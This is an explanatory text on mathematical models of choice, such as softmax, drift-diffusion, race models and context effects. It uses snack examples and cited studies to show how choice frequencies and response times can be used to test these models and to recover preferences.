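A chooser might use *extrema detection* instead of accumulating evidence. She considers one impression at a time, forgets it if it is weak, and chooses as soon as one is strong enough. Suppose each impression takes 0.1 seconds and has the same distribution as Z's gain over that time, which is normal with mean 0.1δ and variance 0.2. She chooses the chocolate if an impression exceeds 0.8 and the nuts if it is below −0.8.

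| Value difference δ | Log-odds | Mean decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.53 |

The log-odds are almost exactly proportional to the value difference, because an impression of 0.8 is exp(0.8δ) times as likely as one of −0.8, and most impressions that trigger a choice are not much larger than that. A good logit fit therefore doesn't show that anyone accumulated evidence.

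Extrema detection is inefficient, because a drift-diffusion process with a threshold of 0.98 would produce nearly the same choices but take only 0.48 seconds on average for a toss-up. But a researcher who doesn't know the person's sensitivity or nondecision time can make either model fit by adjusting both.

The link between accuracy and response time is also less decisive than it seemed. Palmer and colleagues tested it with a ratio of two stimulus strengths, which should be about 3.5 if people accumulate evidence and 1 if they either detect a strong moment of evidence or guess. But the ratio is about 2.8 in the example above, where noise alone can trigger a choice. Their estimate of 3.4 for moving dots still favours accumulation, but their estimate of 2.9 for contrast judgements hardly distinguishes accumulation from detection.

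In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) studied how to tell whether people accumulate evidence in several experimental designs. Strategies without accumulation also produced several commonly accepted signs of it, and an accumulation model could fit data simulated without it. They then designed a moving-dots task on which the models made different predictions. The results ruled out a strategy without accumulation for each participant and confirmed prolonged accumulation in all but one.

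## Many options, accumulated at the same time

The pairwise search of the last two sections discards its evidence after every comparison. Most multi-option models in neuroscience instead give each option its own accumulator, a running total of the evidence for that option, and all the totals grow at the same time. Whether such a model produces softmax depends on how the totals grow and on the rule that ends the decision. One simple version produces softmax exactly, but most others don't, including some that produce an exact logit for two options.

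In a *race model*, the option whose total first reaches a fixed level wins. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) compare the accumulators to horses, which run independently in some models and interact in others. They interact in the two-option drift-diffusion model, because every gain for the chocolate is an equal loss for the nuts.

### The exponential race

Imagine that each snack x has an alarm, and that our chooser takes the snack whose alarm rings first. In any short time dt, an alarm that hasn't rung yet rings with probability r(x) dt, however long she has already waited. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution with rate r(x). Let R be the sum of all the rates. The probability that no alarm has rung by time t is exp(−Rt), so the chocolate's alarm rings first, and does so between t and t + dt, with probability r(a) exp(−Rt) dt. Adding this up over all t gives

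P(a) = r(a)/R.

If r(x) = exp(v(x)), this is softmax with an inverse temperature of 1. For the apple, nuts and chocolate with values 0, 1 and 2, the rates are 1, 2.72 and 7.39 per second, which give the same softmax probabilities as before. Rates of exp(kv(x)) would give an inverse temperature of k.

This race is another form of the older random-error account of softmax. We can write each waiting time as E/exp(v(x)), where E is exponential with rate 1. The negative logarithm of the waiting time is v(x) − ln E, and −ln E has the type I extreme value distribution that the errors must have to produce softmax. The option with the shortest wait is therefore the one with the highest sum of value and error.

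The time of the first alarm is independent of which alarm it is, so a deadline doesn't change the choice probabilities among decisions made before it. But the decision times are implausible. The most likely decision time is zero, and adding options makes decisions faster. With only the nuts and the apple, the first alarm rings after 0.27 seconds on average, and adding the chocolate shortens this to 0.09 seconds. People usually take longer when they have more options, a regularity known as *Hick's law*.

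### When one event is not enough

Suppose each alarm has to ring twice. If two snacks differ in value by 1, their rates differ by a factor of e, and each ring comes from the better snack with probability q = e/(1 + e) = 0.731. The better snack wins if it produces the first two rings, or if the first two are split and it produces the third:

q² + 2q²(1 − q) = 0.822.

A process that stops when one snack *leads* by two rings chooses the better snack with the logit probability, e²/(1 + e²) = 0.881. The race chooses it less often because it also stops at a score of 2–1. The odds that the better snack has won are 7.39 to 1 when the score is 2–0, but only 2.72 to 1 when it is 2–1.

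The race doesn't follow a logit curve with a lower slope either, because its slope isn't constant. Its log-odds are 1.53, 3.20 and 6.95 at value differences of 1, 2 and 4. The slope is 1.5 for close pairs and approaches 2 for very unequal ones, because 2–1 finishes become rare when one snack is much better.

Wang and Zaman use the regularized incomplete beta function to express the two-option choice probability for a race to any number of rings, K. The race to K rings is also a random utility model for any number of options. The total wait for option x is G/exp(v(x)), where G is a sum of K independent exponential times, so the error added to value is −ln G. As K grows, the error's distribution changes from extreme value to normal, and choices move from softmax towards probit.

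Wang and Zaman reject the counting race because it predicts different response times for the two choices, which they did not find in their polls. But in the race to two the difference is small, with an average of 0.63 seconds when the better snack wins and 0.70 seconds when the worse one wins.

### Reading the totals at a deadline

Now let the evidence for each snack x be a Brownian motion X(x) with drift v(x) and variance 1 per second, independent of the others. The difference between any two totals then has variance 2 per second, as in the earlier examples. If the chooser takes the snack with the highest total at a deadline T, her choice probabilities are

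P(a) = ∫ φ(z) Π Φ(z + (v(a) − v(x))√T) dz,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and the product runs over all the other snacks. This is the *multinomial probit* model. Dividing the totals by T shows why, since each becomes the snack's value plus a normal error with standard deviation 1/√T.

After 0.76 seconds, this rule agrees with the logit rule for pairs that differ in value by 1. When only the nuts and the apple are on offer, she picks the nuts with odds of 2.7 to 1. Adding the chocolate raises the odds of nuts over apple to 3.7 to 1, whereas under softmax they would stay at 2.7 to 1. The nuts and the apple both need unusually favourable noise to beat the chocolate, but the apple needs more because its value is further below the chocolate's. Very large errors are so rare in a normal distribution that adding the chocolate reduces the apple's chance of being picked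 by a larger proportion.

### Racing to a fixed level

If the first Brownian total to reach a level B wins instead, each finishing time follows an inverse Gaussian (Wald) distribution. The chance that the chocolate wins is the probability that it finishes at time t and everything else finishes later, integrated over t. We can calculate this integral numerically, but it has no simple form and does not give softmax.

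Choices in this race depend on more than value differences. With B = 1, a snack worth 2 beats one worth 1 in 69 per cent of decisions, but a snack worth 11 beats one worth 10 in only 58 per cent. When values are high, both totals reach the finish sooner, so they have less time to separate. In a fitted logit, this looks like noise that grows with value.

Another race model, the *linear ballistic accumulator*, has no noise within a decision. Each total rises in a straight line from a random starting point, at a speed that varies between decisions. The distributions of starting points and speeds determine the choice probabilities, which are not softmax in general.

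### Leader and runner-up

In a race to a fixed level, stopping doesn't depend on how close the other totals are. The chooser could instead stop when the leading total is β ahead of the second-highest, a rule that McMillen and Holmes analysed in 2006. With two options, this is the drift-diffusion model with threshold β. With n options, only the differences between totals matter, and n − 1 numbers can describe them. Roxin (2019), in *Drift–diffusion models for multiple-alternative forced-choice decision making*, uses such a description, in which the noise is correlated because the differences share totals.

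The mirror-image argument shows why this rule departs from softmax. Swapping the histories of the chocolate and the nuts turns any path on which the chocolate wins into one on which the nuts win at the same moment. If δ is the chocolate's advantage in value over the nuts, the original path is exp(δg) times as likely as the swapped one, where g is the chocolate's final lead over the nuts. This lead equals β when the nuts are the runner-up, but is larger when the apple is, because the nuts are then further behind. The odds of chocolate to nuts are therefore higher than exp(βδ), and they depend on how often a third option comes second.

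The table applies several rules to the three snacks. To simplify the calculation, the rule in the last row counts rings and stops when one snack is two rings ahead of the runner-up.

| Stopping rule | Apple | Nuts | Chocolate | Odds of nuts to apple | Same odds without chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ring (softmax) | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| First to two rings | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.797 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
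| Highest total after 0.76 s | 0.066 | 0.246 | 0.688 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| First lead of two rings | 0.011 | 0.112 | 0.877 | 9.7 | 7.4 |

Only the first rule keeps the odds constant, as Luce's axiom requires. The last rule also produces an exact logit for every pair, so this property does not guarantee softmax on a larger menu.

### Stopping on posterior probability

The *multi-hypothesis sequential test* extends Wald's test to more than two possibilities. Suppose that exactly one of n options is good and that its total drifts upwards faster than the others by g per second. If each option is equally likely to be the good one at the start, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of x as

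exp(gX(x)) / Σ exp(gX(y)),

where the sum runs over all the options y. The test stops when one option's posterior probability reaches a set level p. This formula is a softmax, but of accumulated evidence instead of value, and it describes what the chooser believes, not how often she picks each option.

The evidence changes smoothly, so the leading posterior probability is exactly p when she stops, and she is right with probability p. By symmetry, the other options share the remaining probability equally. With p = 0.9, the odds of choosing the good option over a given bad one are 9 to 1 when there are two options and 18 to 1 when there are three. A logit fitted to each menu would have an inverse temperature 32 per cent higher for the larger menu, although p is the same for both.

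When the options have several different values, there is no comparable formula, but by the swapping argument, choices again won't be exactly softmax. If p is close to 1, the strongest rival accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt, and the test stops at almost the same time as a leader-and-runner-up rule. Srivastava and Leonard say that the race model they use is a continuous approximation to an asymptotically optimal multi-hypothesis test. Asymptotically optimal means that as the tolerated error rate shrinks towards zero, no other test is appreciably faster on average.

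### The random utility behind an accumulator

The exponential race and the deadline rule are both random utility models, with different errors. In *The (Neural) Dynamics of Stochastic Choice*, Webb (2019) derives a random utility model from a general class of bounded accumulation models, in which a decision ends when evidence reaches a limit. His earlier conference abstract, *Dynamic Constraints on the Distribution of Stochastic Choice* (2015), notes that the classic drift-diffusion model is a special case.

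The distribution of the random part depends on response time, and Webb warns that this can bias estimates of preferences. Under the deadline rule, for example, if our chooser spends one second on cheap snacks and four on expensive ones, her errors are twice as large for the cheap snacks. An analyst who assumed the errors were the same size for both would find that she responds twice as strongly to value differences among expensive snacks as among cheap ones, and might mistake this for a difference in taste.

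Webb's proposed remedies are to add variables that analysts usually already have to the choice model, or to use response times or neural recordings. He works through examples with preferences for risk and for brands. His result supports fitting random utility models to choices in general, but not assuming the particular errors that give softmax.

### Three snacks and the eyes

People can't look at every snack at once, so some accumulator models let gaze affect the evidence. The *attentional drift-diffusion model* multiplies the chooser's rating r of any snack she isn't looking at by a factor θ between 0 and 1. With two snacks, the drift is proportional to r(left) − θr(right) while she looks at the left one, and to θr(left) − r(right) while she looks at the right one.

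In the original two-option study, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel estimated θ at about 0.3. Suppose both snacks are rated 5 and the chooser looks at the left one 60 per cent of the time. The average drift then favours the left snack by (0.72 − 0.58) × 5 = 0.7. With equal looking times, a rating difference of about 1.1 points would produce the same drift. If both snacks were rated 10, the same gaze pattern would have the effect of a difference of about 2.2 points. A logit in value does not capture this effect unless it also includes gaze.

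*Multialternative drift-diffusion model predicts the relationship between visual fixations and choice* (Krajbich and Rangel, 2011) extends the model to three options. Each snack has its own accumulator, and the decision ends when one total is far enough ahead of the higher of the other two. As in the two-option experiment, participants rated snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices, while a camera recorded their gaze 50 times a second. With parameters taken from the two-option experiment, the model accurately predicted the relationship between choices, response times and gaze. Reusing the parameters is a stricter test than fitting new ones, and the result suggests that adding a third snack does not require a different kind of decision process.

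The model's assumptions about gaze have held up less well. It assumes that the first look doesn't depend on value, but *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* reports that people were more likely to look first at more valuable options. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021), gaze instead depends on the chooser's current value estimates. Sampling carries a penalty, and samples come only from the snack she is looking at. With three snacks, the best policy strongly favours looking at the two with the highest estimates, since new evidence about them is most likely to change the choice. A single set of parameters accounted reasonably well for gaze in both the two-option and three-option experiments.

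Gaze may also follow a decision that she has already made. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) used earlier two-option experiments to test two predictions of models in which gaze multiplies value. The last look should predict the choice better when both snacks are highly valued, but in four data sets the association either didn't change significantly or became weaker. People should also spend more extra time looking at the chosen snack when they pick the lower-rated one, but this difference didn't appear in any of seven data sets.

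The alternative is an ordinary drift-diffusion process that gaze does not affect. Once the process reaches a threshold, the eyes move to the chosen snack, often before the hand responds. Noise in this model grows with the pair's total value, so a single logit would not fit all pairs. The model explains the tendency to choose the last snack looked at, but not all of the association between looking time and choice. It is therefore still plausible that gaze influences the decision, though probably less than the original model implied.

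### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, illustrate a problem for softmax with a choice between two cars. One is cheap but of poor quality, and the other is better but expensive. Adding a third car can change a buyer's mind about the first two. Three such *context effects* are well known:

- *Similarity*: a new car takes most of its buyers from the original it resembles, like the second chocolate bar in a different wrapper.
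- *Attraction*: a new car that is slightly worse than one of the originals in every respect makes that original more popular.
- *Compromise*: a new car with more extreme features makes the car that is now in the middle more popular.

Each effect changes the odds between the original cars, whereas softmax keeps those odds constant. The similarity effect is the easiest to model. A probit model can produce it if similar cars have correlated errors, because they then tend to do well on the same occasions and split their wins.

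Attraction can be more damaging, because it sometimes raises a car's share above its level before the new car appeared. No random utility model allows this if the values and errors of the original cars stay the same. Whenever the better car has the highest total among three, it also has the highest total among the original two, so adding a car can't increase its share. The same is true of independent races, because an option that finishes ahead of two others would also have finished ahead of either one alone.

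*Multialternative decision field theory*, a model that Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend published in 2001, produces all three effects from one process. At each moment the buyer attends to a single attribute, such as quality, and compares each car with the others on it. Each car's running total rises or falls by its advantage or disadvantage, while a little of the old total leaks away. The totals also inhibit one another, more strongly when the cars are similar.

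The shifts of attention produce the similarity effect. When the buyer thinks about quality, two similar high-quality cars gain together and the cheap one loses. If quality dominates half of her decisions, she might choose each good car a quarter of the time and the cheap car half the time. Adding the second good car would then change the odds of choosing the cheap car over the original good car from 1:1 to 2:1.

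Inhibition produces attraction because a car that is worse than its neighbour on both attributes keeps losing comparisons, so its total becomes negative. If 0.1 times that total is subtracted from the neighbour's at each step, a total of −2 adds 0.2 to the neighbour's. The cheap car is too different from the worse car to be inhibited much by it, so it gets little or no boost. Compromise also depends on inhibition. The middle car is close enough to both extremes to compete strongly with them, which makes their totals rise and fall together, so they split their wins. Usher and McClelland later objected that inhibition from a negative total is biologically implausible, and their own accumulator model relies on loss aversion instead.

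Attraction can also result from sensible inference. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a model by Natenzon in which the buyer starts out believing that the cars' values come from independent standard normal distributions. She receives correlated noisy signals about the cars and picks the one with the highest expected value. Suppose two of three cars are similar and so easy to compare that she quickly learns which is better, but she knows nothing else. The better car then has an expected value of 0.56, the worse one −0.56, and the third still 0, so she should choose the better one. This advantage fades as she learns more about all three.

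Trueblood et al. found all three effects in a single perceptual task, so the effects are not limited to shopping or preferences. Some later experiments with other visual stimuli did not find attraction, possibly because people could compare the inferior option equally easily with both of the others. Softmax may still work for menus without unusually similar options, but a good fit on those menus is weak evidence that it will predict choices when a near-copy is added.

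### Parallel totals or pairwise comparisons?

Parallel accumulation makes better use of evidence than pairwise search. With the three snacks and a threshold of 1, the pairwise chooser picks the chocolate about 65 per cent of the time under a late deadline, and extra time doesn't help. If she keeps a total for each snack and compares the totals after three seconds, she picks the chocolate 89 per cent of the time.

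That comparison is a little unfair, because three accumulators take in more evidence per second than a choice between two snacks does. But if she divides the same amount of evidence equally among all three, so that each total grows for the equivalent of two seconds, she still picks the chocolate 83 per cent of the time. The pairwise chooser could match that rate only by raising her threshold, which slows every comparison.

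Baldassi and colleagues accept that simultaneous accumulation is efficient in itself, but they object that it conflicts with the known limits of attention and working memory, which make a sequence of pairwise comparisons more natural. They leave open whether pairwise comparison is the best procedure under those limits, and say that answering this would require a model of the memory constraints.

The limit on attention is the weaker part of the argument. Callaway and colleagues' chooser looks at one snack at a time but remembers her estimates of the others, so she doesn't have to discard anything. The disagreement is mainly about memory, since she seems able to keep three running totals but not 36, unless she tracks only a few good candidates.

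Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, had 49 people make 200 choices each, without a time limit, from menus of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks. In less than half of these choices, people picked the last snack they had looked at, so they were not simply stopping at the first one that was good enough. As a decision went on, they increasingly returned to snacks they had already seen and looked more at those they rated highly.

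The researchers compared three models of how people choose a snack. In the first, people search until they are likely to be satisfied with the best snack seen so far. In the second, each snack has an independent accumulator that starts when the person first looks at it. In the third, the accumulators measure each snack's evidence relative to the others. The search model fitted choices and response times slightly better than the other two, but the relative accumulators gave the best overall account of choices, response times and the link between gaze and choice.

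These results show that accumulators can describe choices from large menus, but the models compared did not include a pairwise search that discards its evidence. Returning to earlier snacks is compatible with both. The strongest support for pairwise comparison comes from more complex choices. *Overt visual attention in the formation of preference* reports that a model with competing accumulators best predicted simple choices, while a model that compares two options at a time on a single attribute best explained complex ones. But in these complex choices people seem to compare prices with prices and qualities with qualities, whereas the Metropolis-DDM algorithm compares the overall values of two options.

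## Testing the logit rule and recovering values from data

Different processes can produce almost the same choice curve, so a good logit fit to one set of choices is weak evidence about which process produced them. An analyst can learn more by repeating the choices under different deadlines, and even more by recording how long each choice takes.

### Comparing deadlines

Luce's axiom is the first thing to test, because an analyst can check it at a single deadline. If our snack chooser sees only pairs, the axiom requires her log-odds for chocolate over nuts plus those for nuts over apple to equal those for chocolate over apple. A probit chooser nearly passes, since the first two log-odds are 1.00 each and the third is 2.10. Violations are much easier to detect with larger menus. Under the multinomial probit rule, adding the chocolate raised the odds of nuts to apple from 2.7 to 3.7.

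The second check compares deadlines. Suppose she picks chocolate over nuts more often than she picks nuts over the apple when she has one second. She should then do the same when she has four. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this *Consistency*: for any two deadlines s and t,

p_t(a,b) > p_t(c,d) exactly when p_s(a,b) > p_s(c,d),

where p_t(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b at deadline t. In their example, people guess whether a QR code has more black squares or more white ones. If the first code has a larger black majority than the second, people should answer "black" more often for the first, however long they have to look.

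They prove that Luce's axiom and Consistency together give softmax with fixed values, in which only the noise level λ(t) depends on the deadline. Luce's axiom implies that every option has a score at each deadline, and the differences between scores rank the preferences by strength. If the options vary continuously, like chocolate bars of every possible size, that ranking determines the scores except for their zero point and unit. The scores at two deadlines can then differ only in zero point and unit, and changing the unit is equivalent to changing the noise level.

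With only a few snacks, comparing rankings isn't enough to test the logit rule. Suppose a chooser has a threshold of 1.442 and guesses evenly if she hasn't decided within half a second. At value differences of 1, 2 and 4, her log-odds are 0.44, 0.93 and 2.20 with this deadline, and 1.44, 2.88 and 5.77 without one. The order is the same, so she passes the ranking test, but the largest log-odds are five times the smallest with the deadline and four times without it. An analyst with few snacks should therefore check whether the log-odds at one deadline are a constant multiple of those at another.

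### Separating value from bias

If the ranking changes between deadlines, an initial bias may be the cause. The table shows invented data, with log-odds in brackets, for a chooser who habitually buys nuts. In the first column she has to answer at once.

| Choice | At once | After 1 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts over apple | 73% (1.0) | 82% (1.5) | 92% (2.5) |
| Chocolate over apple | 50% (0) | 73% (1.0) | 95% (3.0) |
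| Chocolate over nuts | 27% (−1.0) | 38% (−0.5) | 62% (0.5) |

These choices violate Consistency. After one second, she appears to prefer nuts to the apple more strongly than she prefers chocolate to the apple, but after four seconds the order reverses. An analyst who saw only the one-second data would conclude that she likes nuts best.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead look at how deliberation changes the odds. Write L_t(x,y) for the log-odds of x over y at deadline t, and subtract the log-odds of the immediate choice:

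W_t(x,y) = L_t(x,y) − L_0(x,y).

They call W the *weight of evidence*. After one second it is 0.5 for nuts over apple, 1.0 for chocolate over apple and 0.5 for chocolate over nuts. After four seconds all three are three times as large, so their ranking has not changed. The version of Consistency that allows for bias requires this ranking to stay the same over time. Together with Luce's axiom, it gives a softmax in which each option's score is value/λ(t) plus a fixed bias.

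The three parts of the score follow directly. We give the apple a value of 0 and the chocolate a value of 1, since choices can't determine the zero point or the unit. Then

- bias of x = L_0(x, apple), which is 1.0 for nuts and 0 for chocolate;
- value of x = W_t(x, apple)/W_t(chocolate, apple), which is 0.5 for nuts at either deadline;
- λ(t) = 1/W_t(chocolate, apple), which is 1 after one second and 0.33 after four.

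She therefore likes chocolate best and values the nuts halfway between the chocolate and the apple. Even the one-second data suggest that she prefers chocolate to nuts when we compare them with her immediate choices, because a second's thought raised chocolate's share against nuts from 27 to 38 per cent.

This softmax would not fit if the estimated value of nuts were 0.5 at one deadline and 0.3 at the other. A fixed starting point in a diffusion process causes this kind of failure, because it adds less to the log-odds at a higher threshold and so its effect seems to shrink as people take more time. The failure would be more drastic if the weight of evidence changed sign, which could happen if shoppers read the price first and the ingredients later, and the two favored opposite choices.

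Estimates of the noise level λ(t) would rise with time rather than fall if longer deadlines made choices worse. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen when generous deadlines lead to procrastination, distraction and fatigue.

The immediate choice is the hardest part to measure, since nobody can answer instantly. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue that the delay, probably less than a second, is negligible if the other deadlines are much longer. Without data on immediate choices, an analyst can still recover the relative values from changes in log-odds between two later deadlines. But the analyst can't tell how much of the remaining log-odds is bias, because a bias proportional to value is indistinguishable from a lower noise level.

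### The threshold from response times

For a drift-diffusion process with an unbiased start and a constant threshold, log-odds are βδ and the mean decision time is β(2P − 1)/δ. Multiplying them removes the drift, and rearranging gives

β² = mean decision time × log-odds/(2P − 1).

Suppose someone chooses chocolate over nuts 80.9 per cent of the time, taking 0.89 seconds on average. The log-odds of choosing chocolate are 1.44, so β² = 0.89 × 1.44/0.618 = 2.08 and β = 1.44. Dividing the log-odds by β gives a drift of 1.00.

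One pair of options can't test the model, because two parameters can always be matched to two measurements. To test it, we can check whether other pairs give the same threshold. In the model, she decides how much evidence she wants before she knows how different the options are, so an easy pair changes the drift but not the threshold. If she chooses the chocolate over the apple 94.7 per cent of the time and averages 0.64 seconds per choice, the formula again gives a threshold of 1.44.

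The analyst must first subtract nondecision time. Nondecision time may be roughly constant when the options are pictures of snacks, but *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that it can depend on the text when people have to read the options. The table shows the thresholds an analyst would estimate from several processes.

| Process | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
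|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold of 1.442 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| The same, with 0.35 s of nondecision time left in | 1.70 | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| Threshold falling from 2 to zero over two seconds | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.56 |
| Constant threshold of 1.442, drift varying with η = 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

Estimates that rise as the pairs get easier therefore suggest either leftover nondecision time or a falling threshold. Choosing the nondecision time that makes the estimates equal can hide a real change in the threshold. For example, subtracting 0.2 seconds from the decision times in the third row gives estimates of 1.10, 1.11 and 1.10, as if the threshold were constant. An analyst can distinguish the two explanations by comparing fast and slow choices within one pair, since a falling threshold makes the slow ones less accurate.

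The last row is more worrying because, when the drift varies between trials, the estimates agree with each other but are all about 6 per cent too low. A biased starting point has a similar effect. With β = 1 and ζ = 0.5, value differences from −2 to 4 give estimates between 0.87 and 0.91. Response times for the two choices reveal both problems, since variable drift makes errors slower than correct answers and a biased start makes choices of the favoured option faster.

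If noise grows with value, the estimated threshold falls as the total value of a pair rises, even when the difference in value stays the same. For example, if σ² = v(a) + v(b) and the true threshold is 1, the estimate is 0.82 for options worth 2 and 1, and 0.31 for options worth 11 and 10. An analyst should therefore plot the estimates against each pair's total value as well as against the difference.

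It is best to make these comparisons separately for each person. Wang and Zaman report that students in the online polls took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and L'Hôpital, and picked Gauss 89 per cent of the time. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and picked *Titanic* 59 per cent of the time. The formula gives thresholds of 2.3 for the mathematicians and 3.0 for the films. The students may have been more careful about films, but differences in their preferences could also explain the gap. If nine in ten students preferred Gauss, the rest preferred L'Hôpital, and each chose their favourite about 99 per cent of the time, two seconds would fit a threshold of about 3, the same as for the films.

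Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose using choices between two options to test the account of choices from larger menus. Under each level of time pressure, an analyst estimates the threshold β from choices between two options and λ from choices among many. If people search a menu by comparing two options at a time, and complete enough comparisons, β should be proportional to 1/λ. If β doubled between two conditions while 1/λ barely changed, that would be evidence against the pairwise algorithm, or at least against the assumption that people use the same threshold in both tasks.

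### A test for thresholds of any shape

*Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the threshold is constant. Its test uses the whole distribution of decision times for one pair of options.

Let p(t) be the probability of choosing a among decisions made at time t, and let L(t) be the corresponding log-odds. With an unbiased start, L(t) = δb(t), where b(t) is the threshold at that time. Decisions made at time t end with mean net evidence b(t)(2p(t) − 1), and the average of this over all decisions is δ times the mean decision time. Replacing b(t) with L(t)/δ gives

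δ² = average of (2p(t) − 1)L(t) / mean decision time.

The numerator is the *choice imbalance*, which is zero when both options are equally likely and grows as choices become more one-sided. Once we know the drift, the threshold at each moment is b(t) = L(t)/δ. In the example with a falling threshold, the average imbalance and the mean decision time at δ = 1 are both 0.74, so the estimated drift is 1. She picks the better snack 82 per cent of the time after half a second and 62 per cent after 1.5 seconds. The corresponding log-odds are about 1.5 and 0.5, and these are also the thresholds at those times because the estimated drift is 1.

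The formulas return a drift and a threshold for almost any data, including data from a process that has neither. The analyst therefore tests the estimates afterwards by simulating a diffusion with that drift and threshold and comparing the simulated and observed shares of decisions in each time interval. If the chi-square statistic for this comparison is too large, no unbiased drift-diffusion process with that kind of threshold fits. For example, if accuracy is the same at every decision time, the estimated threshold is constant. Only one distribution of decision times is compatible with that threshold, whereas the means alone would fit any distribution.

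With several pairs, two more conditions must hold. Every pair must give the same threshold function, and the drifts must add up, so that the drift for chocolate over apple equals the drift for chocolate over nuts plus the drift for nuts over apple. Checking the second condition tests whether the drift is a difference between two values. The statistical test in the paper covers only one pair.

A rejection does not identify the cause, which could be a biased start, variable drift or nondecision time that the analyst failed to remove. Users of the 2019 preprint also need to check the units, because its theorem and simulations set σ = 1, but its sample formulas give a drift and threshold √2 times as large, which are right for σ² = 2.

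Passing this test supports the diffusion model but not the logit rule, because data generated with a falling threshold also pass, even though their overall choice probabilities are not exactly logit. The logit rule also requires the estimated threshold to be flat.

### What choice frequencies leave open

Small value differences and a low threshold can flatten a choice curve in exactly the same way, and an early deadline can flatten it too. The following three choosers all pick the better snack 61 per cent of the time when it is rated one point higher.

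| Chooser | Threshold | Drift per rating point | Mean decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.44 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Nearly indifferent | 1.442 | 0.305 | 1.02 |
| Interrupted at 0.5 s, then guesses | 1.442 | 1 | 0.44 |

Response times distinguish the first two choosers, and the threshold formula gives the right answer for both. For the interrupted chooser, the formula gives a threshold of 0.94, which describes neither her caution nor her tastes. The distribution of her response times would reveal the interruption, because 65 per cent of her decisions end at exactly half a second. A real deadline would blur this peak, but an analyst should still look for one before interpreting any average.

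A shop that finds a shallow choice curve might conclude that customers don't care which snack they get, and stop stocking the better one. But the curve could also be shallow because customers were in a hurry, in which case the better snack would still be worth stocking.

### Preferences without assumptions about noise

Both the logit and the probit rule assume a symmetric error distribution. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without some such assumption, we can infer nothing about average preferences from choice frequencies.

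In their example, a person chooses between one dollar for certain and a lottery ticket that pays 20 dollars with probability 1/20. Her attitude to risk varies between occasions. She takes the safe dollar 60 per cent of the time, when she slightly prefers it. The rest of the time she likes the lottery much more, so her average utility is 0.05 higher for the lottery. An analyst who assumed symmetric errors would wrongly conclude that she prefers the safe dollar on average.

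Response times can help reveal a person's average preference between options a and b if a larger difference in utility on a given occasion always leads to a faster choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues need no other assumption about how time depends on utility. Their criterion amounts to ordering all the person's choices from fastest to slowest and keeping a running count of each option. If the count for a is never below the count for b, they prefer a on average.

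Being ahead at every point means that, for any size s, differences larger than s in favour of a are at least as common as those in favour of b. The average difference is the first frequency minus the second, added up over all s, so it can't be negative.

In the lottery example, the ticket leads through the fastest 46 per cent of choices and the safe dollar leads after that. Neither option is always ahead, so the criterion doesn't show which she prefers, but it does prevent the mistake. With symmetric errors, or with a drift-diffusion process that starts without bias, the better option is always ahead. For the diffusion process, this is because the odds at each decision time, exp(δb(t)), never favour the worse option.

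An initial bias undermines the argument because it speeds up choices for reasons unrelated to value. If two snacks are equally good, β = 1 and the starting point is 0.5 in favour of the chocolate, then the chocolate is ahead at every decision time, and an analyst using the criterion would infer a strict preference for it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of response times. An analyst who suspects a habit should swap the positions of the options or vary the deadline before applying the criterion.

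With stronger assumptions, we can also use response times to predict choices that nobody has observed. Suppose someone picks chocolate over an apple 80 per cent of the time and nuts over the apple 60 per cent of the time. To predict how often she would pick chocolate over nuts, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the errors have the same symmetric distribution for every pair, without specifying its shape. They find the response time θ within which she makes 1/(2 × 0.6), or about 83 per cent, of her choices of nuts over the apple. The predicted probability is 0.8 times the share of her choices of chocolate over the apple that she makes within θ.

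If θ is 2.5 seconds and she has made 91 per cent of those chocolate choices by then, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.73. The logit rule gives the same answer. It divides odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 1.5 to 1 to get 2.67 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73. The two agree because these times come from logistic errors. In real data, a clear disagreement would give reason to doubt either the logit's error distribution or the assumed link between utility and time.

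That link is only approximate for a drift-diffusion process, in which time and choice are independent for any one pair. With a threshold of 1, the procedure predicts 70 per cent instead of the correct 73. Small disagreements are therefore not evidence against a diffusion process.

### Softmax in models of learning

Psychologists often fit softmax to tasks in which people learn from rewards. In a typical reinforcement-learning model, a person keeps an expected reward for each action and adjusts it after every trial by a fraction (the *learning rate*) of the *prediction error*, which is the reward she received minus the reward she expected. If she expects 0.4, receives 1 and has a learning rate of 0.1, her new expectation is 0.46. Softmax then converts the difference between two expected rewards into a choice probability. Researchers call its inverse temperature *reward sensitivity*.

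*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) replaces the softmax step with a drift-diffusion process. With σ = 1, the drift is c times the difference in expected reward, and the distance between the two thresholds is α. The choice probabilities are exactly softmax with reward sensitivity αc if the starting point is unbiased, and only approximately softmax if it is biased.

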